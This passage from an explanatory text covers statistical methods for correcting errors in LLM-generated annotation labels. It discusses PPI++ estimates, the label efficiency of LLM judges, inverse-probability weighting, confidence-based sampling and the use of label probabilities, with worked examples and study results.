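Suppose people check 200 random labels from the running example and find 24 errors (12%). The checker had flagged 48 of these 200 labels (24%) but only 21.5% of the full set, so the sample probably contains too many difficult texts. The method chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.35. The estimated error rate is then 12% + 0.35 × (21.5% − 24%), or about 11.1%. With a useless checker, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 12%. In a large set with the same rates, 200 human-checked labels would give about the same precision as 258 would without the checker. As Fiedler reports, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge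 Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

### When a checker saves human labels

Choi and colleagues asked when people should spend their time measuring a checker's error rates and when they should check the answers directly. They compared the number of human labels that each approach needs for the same precision:

label efficiency = labels needed for direct checking / labels needed to measure the checker's error rates

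A value above 1 means the checker saves human work. For the running example, the formula gives 0.29, so the researcher would need about 3.4 times as many human labels with the checker as without it.

They tested this on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Eight models each judged the other seven models' answers, which made 56 pairs and 413,562 judgements. Only six pairs had a label efficiency above 1. No pair did on 1,000 questions with images from a second set, MMMU-Pro.

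Most of the models reliably accepted right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones. Raw accuracy can obscure this when most answers are right. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but accepting every answer would have been about 81% accurate, because GPT-5.5 got that share of the questions right. The label efficiency of this pair was only 0.25. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, with 89% accuracy and a label efficiency of 1.45.

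Even these six results are optimistic. The calculation assumes that the model's judgements are free and that the researcher can pick right and wrong answers in the ideal proportion, although nobody knows which are which before checking them. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the judgements, the checker saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs. At $0.50 per human label, only two of the six pairs would have saved money.

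The formulas apply to any yes-or-no check, including checks of annotation labels. The count of 6 in 56 can't be applied to annotation because it depends on the models and on questions with definite answers, but the formulas suggest that saving human labels is no easier there. If 90% of the labels are correct and the checker catches 80% of the errors, it saves human labels only if it flags fewer than about 4.5% of the correct ones. With 90% of labels correct, none of the checks whose break-even accuracy was compared earlier would save human labels. GPT-4o's check of its own email codes would have a label efficiency of about 0.5, and Metzger's translation panel, with its weighted rates, about 0.7.

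The ratings are more useful for deciding which labels people should check. If the researcher divides the running example's labels into the four rating bands used earlier and draws 200 in proportion to the size of each band, the resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 300 labels drawn at random. With 200 human labels, Choi and colleagues' estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when they drew in proportion to band size and by 4.6 points when they drew equal numbers from each band. Most of its answers fell in one band, so drawing equally left that band with too few checks.

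The human labels in annotation can also be wrong, a problem that multiple-choice questions avoid. Suppose coders reject 5% of the correct labels and accept 10% of the wrong ones. If the true error rate is 10%, they will report 13.5%, and a larger sample won't fix this. Choi and colleagues show that the same correction works for people: (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. It requires a set of carefully settled labels to measure the coders' own error rates.

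### How partial review can bias a study

Correcting only the flagged labels makes the labels more accurate, but it can make a study's result worse. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 messages in the running example are really requests for repairs. The model wrongly labels 50 other messages REPAIR and gives 50 real repair requests some other label. These errors cancel out, so the model's count of 400 is correct. The checker then flags 48 of the false REPAIR labels but only 32 of the missed requests, because a wrong REPAIR label is easier to spot. Reviewers correct all 80, which raises accuracy from 90% to 98% but lowers the count of repair requests from 400 to 384.

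Remaining errors can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose repair requests make up 40% of the messages from both the north and the south of the city, with 500 messages from each. The city has removed several benches in the south, and both the labelling model and the checker fail to apply the rule about restoring things. After the review, 20 errors remain, all of them messages from the south that request new benches but are labelled REPAIR. The measured share of repair requests is now 44% in the south and 40% in the north. With 1,000 messages this difference could easily be due to chance, but with 10,000 messages and the same error rates it would be statistically significant, even though the true shares are equal.

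### Weighting by inverse probability

Researchers can correct the results by giving every label, including those the language model passed, a known chance of being checked by a human, and weighting each correction by the inverse of that chance. For example, if a label had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, its correction counts ten times.

In the example with 400 repair requests, reviewers read all 215 flagged labels, so each of the 80 corrections there counts once. They also read a random tenth of the 785 passed labels, or about 78, so each correction there counts ten times. Suppose they find two errors in this sample, both missed repair requests. The estimated number of errors in the original set is 80 + 2 × 10 = 100. The estimated number of repair requests is 384 + 2 × 10 = 404, close to the true 400. Errors among the unread labels remain in the data, but the estimate allows for them.

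The estimate is right on average, but any one sample can make it too high or too low. If the reviewers had found no errors among the 78 labels, the estimate would have stayed at 384, and if they had found three missed requests, it would have risen to 414. The standard error is about 13 messages, not much less than the uncorrected count's error of 16. In a set ten times as large, the uncorrected count would be off by 160 and the weighted count would have a standard error of about 42, so weighting helps much more. For smaller sets, the reviewers can read a larger share of the passed labels. Reading a quarter of them reduces the standard error to about 8.

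### Choosing texts by their predicted error

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) replace the two fixed chances of a human check with a separate chance for each text. A model first labels every text. It is then given each text again with its label and prompted for the probability that the label fits, which is a form of audit rating. As people label the first batches, a small program learns to predict the size of the model's error from this rating. The chance of a human check is proportional to the square root of the predicted squared error. For a yes-or-no code, this is the square root of the predicted error rate.

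Taking the square root keeps the method from concentrating too heavily on doubtful labels. If people can check 200 labels in the running example and the program predicts the error rates found earlier for the four bands, the plan is:

| Rating | Labels | Share wrong | Chance of a human check | Human checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 75 | 66% | 66% | 49 | 1.5 |
| 7–12 | 140 | 22% | 38% | 53 | 2.6 |
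| 13–14 | 96 | 6% | 20% | 19 | 5.1 |
| 15–20 | 689 | 2% | 11% | 79 | 8.8 |

Labels in the lowest band are wrong 33 times as often as those in the highest band, but are only about six times as likely to be checked by a human. The highest band still gets the most checks because it contains so many labels.

To estimate the share of texts with a certain code, the method averages this quantity over all the texts:

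λ × model label + (human label − λ × model label) × checked / chance of a human check

The labels are 1 if the code applies and 0 if it doesn't. "Checked" is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, so the second part of the formula disappears for texts that no person labelled. λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model's labels. At 1 the estimate uses them fully, as in the repair example, and at 0 it ignores them. The program chooses the value that gives the most precise result. Similar formulas work for regressions.

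Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on three datasets already fully labelled by people: online requests labelled for politeness, headlines about global warming for stance, and news articles for political leaning. They estimated five quantities, using 500 human labels for each. The table shows how many extra human labels the model's help was worth, and how often a nominal 90% confidence interval from the model's labels alone contained the value from the full human data.

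| Quantity | Gain, chosen by confidence | Gain, chosen at random | Coverage, model labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

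A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels with the model were as informative as 650 without it. The method's intervals contained the full-data value at least 91% of the time.

Using model labels instead of human labels can reverse a result, as happened with the headlines. Headlines with affirming words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern according to GPT-4o's labels, but less likely according to the human labels. This happened even though GPT-4o agreed with people better on this task than on the other two, with a kappa of 0.57.

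The ratings probably account for only part of these gains. The random version in the table also fixed λ at 1, which meant relying fully on the model's labels, so some of the difference may come from tuning λ. For the two politeness effects, the chance of a human check also depended on which words a text contained, which may explain much of the 319% gain. When Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the ratings in the headline task, the gain shrank but stayed positive. Bad ratings therefore waste some human effort, but the estimates remain valid because the researcher still knows how likely each text was to be checked.

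### Testing corrections on 2,361 hypotheses

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested such corrections on a much larger scale. The title refers to "p-hacking", trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

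GPT-4o, the best of these now old models, found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the real differences and got the direction of another 4% wrong. The study's overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference, was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. Newer models probably do better, but high accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

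For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, so a researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it. An audit adds more such choices, so it is safer to settle the checker, its prompt and the threshold before looking at the results.

The study also tested whether confidence helps to decide which texts people should label. Its confidence prompt closely followed that of Gligorić and colleagues. For political advertisements, for example, the model rated how likely it was that the advertisement had the tone the model had chosen. An appendix has calibration plots of these ratings for all the tasks, so researchers can check the task closest to their own.

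People then labelled either random texts, the texts with the lowest confidence, or texts chosen by the learned method of Gligorić and colleagues. How the researchers chose the texts mattered much less than how they used the human labels. When they replaced the model's labels with human ones only for these texts, 30% to 38% of the cases without a real difference still came out significant. This procedure resembles correcting flagged labels and then analysing the data as if people had labelled all of it, although here people labelled at most 1,000 texts per task, often a small part of the data.

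The full method of Gligorić and colleagues, including the weights, reduced false findings to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures. Analysing 1,000 random human labels without the model gave the lowest average risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%.

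This seems to conflict with the gains that Gligorić and colleagues found over human labels alone, but the two studies used different measures. Gligorić and colleagues compared the precision of five estimates, while *Large Language Model Hacking* counted whether results fell on the right side of a significance threshold. The promise that the model's labels can't hurt also holds only for large samples, because with few human labels the program has little data for choosing λ. A researcher can compute the estimate with and without the model's labels, and a disagreement between the two is a reason to be wary.

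### Keeping probabilities instead of hard labels

All these methods start from a single label for each text, which discards the model's assessment of the alternatives. *Beyond Hard Labels* tested whether keeping the full set of probabilities helps. Three models classified news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, giving a probability for every category. A sentence might get 0.55 for "factual", 0.35 for "mixed" and 0.10 for "opinion". The researchers ran the same regressions twice, once with these probabilities and once with only the most probable category. One regression compared how much opinion left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news outlets publish.

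Without human labels, the probabilities gave more accurate results in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With a few hundred human judgements to correct the estimates, the probabilities gave more accurate results in all nine. They reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% when the correction used the model's output directly, and by 0.6% to 4% when a small program was first trained to predict the human label from that output.

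With the second kind of correction, keeping the probabilities instead of hard labels reduced the number of human judgements needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences and 7% to 11% for protests, at the smaller budgets tested. The reduction was smaller for comments about hate speech, and with fewer than 150 human-labelled comments, the probabilities from GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than its hard labels.

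The probabilities seem to help because they carry information beyond the chosen label. Five people had judged each news sentence, and among sentences that a model called factual, those with a higher probability generally had more human votes for "factual". The same was true of "opinion" but not of "mixed". In a simulation where the probabilities contained nothing beyond the chosen label, their advantage disappeared under the learned correction.

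Correcting the estimates did not always make them more accurate. On the protest reports, all three models' uncorrected labels gave smaller errors than the learned correction with 450 human labels. The models' bias was small there, and the correction added more random error than the bias it removed. On the news sentences, Qwen3-32B's results were more biased, and correction helped. A researcher needs some human labels to tell which case applies.

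These probabilities came from the labelling step, and the study did not test audit ratings. Still, it makes sense to store ratings as well as flags, because a researcher who saves only the flags can't later sample texts by rating band or train a program to predict the errors.
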